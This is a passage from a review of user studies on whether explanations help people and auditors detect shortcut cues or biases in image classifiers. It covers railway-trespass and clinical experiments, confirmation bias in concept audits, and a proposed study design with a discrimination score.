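People may fail to object to a spurious cue even when an explanation makes it easy to see. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, showed 59 people photographs of trespassers near railway tracks, each with a simulated AI's verdict on whether the situation was dangerous. To explain each verdict, they showed five other pictures and told participants that the AI considered these similar to the original. If all five had the same background as the original, the AI was probably using the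 background.

The participants rated how well the AI had done its job, from 0 to 100. They gave higher ratings when the pictures matched the original in the person's distance from the tracks, which is relevant to danger (60.1 when the distance matched, 48.5 when it varied). Matching the background made no statistically significant difference (55.0 when it matched, 53.6 when it varied). Only five people clearly preferred varied backgrounds, while 14 preferred matching ones and 40 showed little preference.

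Participants had been warned that overly similar pictures raise doubts about whether an AI will handle new situations. Even so, when the action matched but the person's distance and direction varied, they gave higher ratings if the background matched too. An auditor would expect matching backgrounds from an AI that has learned a shortcut.

Müller and Klausing suggest that people replaced the hard question of what the AI uses with the easier one of what matters in the scene. The background doesn't matter to danger, so they ignored it. But the researchers asked participants to rate the AI's performance and didn't ask whether it used the background, so some may have noticed the cue without objecting to it. The participants were also novices, and the AI was not real.

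### Studies with clinicians

The evidence so far suggests that explanations do little to help clinicians notice when a model relies on the wrong signs, even though clinicians know which signs should matter. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment in which 457 clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure between April 2022 and January 2023. Without AI, they identified the causes correctly about 73% of the time. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reports that a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding image-based explanations recovered only 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The estimate is compatible with anything from a slight harm to a gain of about seven points, so the explanations may have helped a little, but they fell well short of restoring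 the lost accuracy.

Those explanations did not use concepts. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers that first predict named concepts and then use them to choose a class. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin lesions with the help of such a classifier, which diagnosed 70% of them correctly. Participants could change any concept with a slider and see whether the classifier's diagnosis changed. In a second experiment, 104 lay people played blackjack with advice from a similar model.

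The concept explanations brought people's decisions closer to the model's, but did not significantly improve people's accuracy. Furby and colleagues also found that people sometimes trusted the model when they shouldn't have. The sliders let users test what the classifier relies on, but only 7 of the 12 clinicians and 23 of the 52 card players who had them made any changes. All the clinicians had concept explanations, so their results don't show how they would have done without them.

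*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reviews related work and similarly concludes that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but doesn't necessarily help them tell good advice from bad. Expertise may offer some protection. In skin-diagnosis experiments the paper cites, explanations made lay people more inclined to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

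Unlike a clinician deciding whether to accept one diagnosis, an auditor looks for a pattern across many. None of these studies tested professional auditors, so how well they read concept scores remains unknown.

### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits an existing belief and to accept it too easily. In a concept audit, an auditor who sees a plausible score for a concept they expected may stop investigating too early.

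In the planted-cue experiments, scores for medical concepts did not show which networks relied on a hospital tag. An auditor who saw a high score for "finger joints" and checked no further would approve the defective networks along with the normal ones.

Suspicion can mislead an auditor in the same way. Suppose an auditor suspects a gender bias in 40 classes and is right about 20 of them. "Female" scores high for 18 of the biased classes and for 8 of the others. The auditor is surprised by the 14 low scores, checks those classes with edited photographs, and finds the two biases that TCAV missed. The auditor expected the high scores and doesn't check them, so the final report lists 28 biases, 8 of them false. Checking the high scores just as carefully would have removed the false ones.

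The user studies offer only indirect evidence that auditors behave like this, because none of them recorded what auditors did after finding the score they expected. Müller and Klausing note that people's ratings of an AI depend strongly on whether they agree with its decision. In the earlier experiments with abuse classifiers, people kept gendered features because the phrases looked relevant to abuse.

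The wording of a task may lead participants to miss a learned bias. In a user study for *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), the instructions for one classifier ask participants to mark concepts that "seem irrelevant or non-causal". This makes sense for removing snow from a wolf classifier. However, it asks people to judge what ought to matter, so they could overlook a stereotype that seems natural to them.

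### What a better study would measure

A better study would give professional auditors both biased and unbiased classifiers without telling them which cues to look for. The researchers would need to know how strongly each classifier relies on each cue, and the cues should include weak associations as well as planted tags. For each classifier, the auditors would say whether it is biased, name the cue, and state how confident they are. They would answer separately whether they would deploy it.

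Testing whether people can find a bias with an explanation is more informative than asking them whether the explanation looks right. In the user study for *DEXTER* (2025), a method for explaining image classifiers, 100 people judged how well its pictures matched what the classifier attended to. A high rating would not show that people could use the pictures to find an unknown bias.

The unbiased classifiers are essential because anyone can find every bias by calling every classifier biased. A simple score takes this into account:

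$$\text{discrimination} = \text{share of biased classifiers flagged} - \text{share of unbiased classifiers flagged}$$

An auditor who flags nine of ten biased classifiers and eight of ten unbiased ones scores 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. Another who flags six of the biased classifiers and one of the unbiased ones scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, despite finding fewer biases.

The study should compare TCAV with predictions alone, with a sorted grid of pictures, and with meaningless scores that look like real ones. The last comparison shows whether people respond to the content of an explanation or merely to having one. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a 1,150-participant experiment with such a control, in which uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting a classifier's decisions than no explanation did.

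A study also needs enough judgements to detect an effect. If TCAV raised the share of correct judgements from 60% to 75%, a study with one judgement per person would need about 150 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. It is hard to recruit that many professional auditors, so each should judge many classifiers.

To measure confirmation bias, researchers could give some auditors a plausible but false suspicion about a classifier and give others none. They would then record which concepts each auditor tested, in what order, and after which result the auditor stopped.
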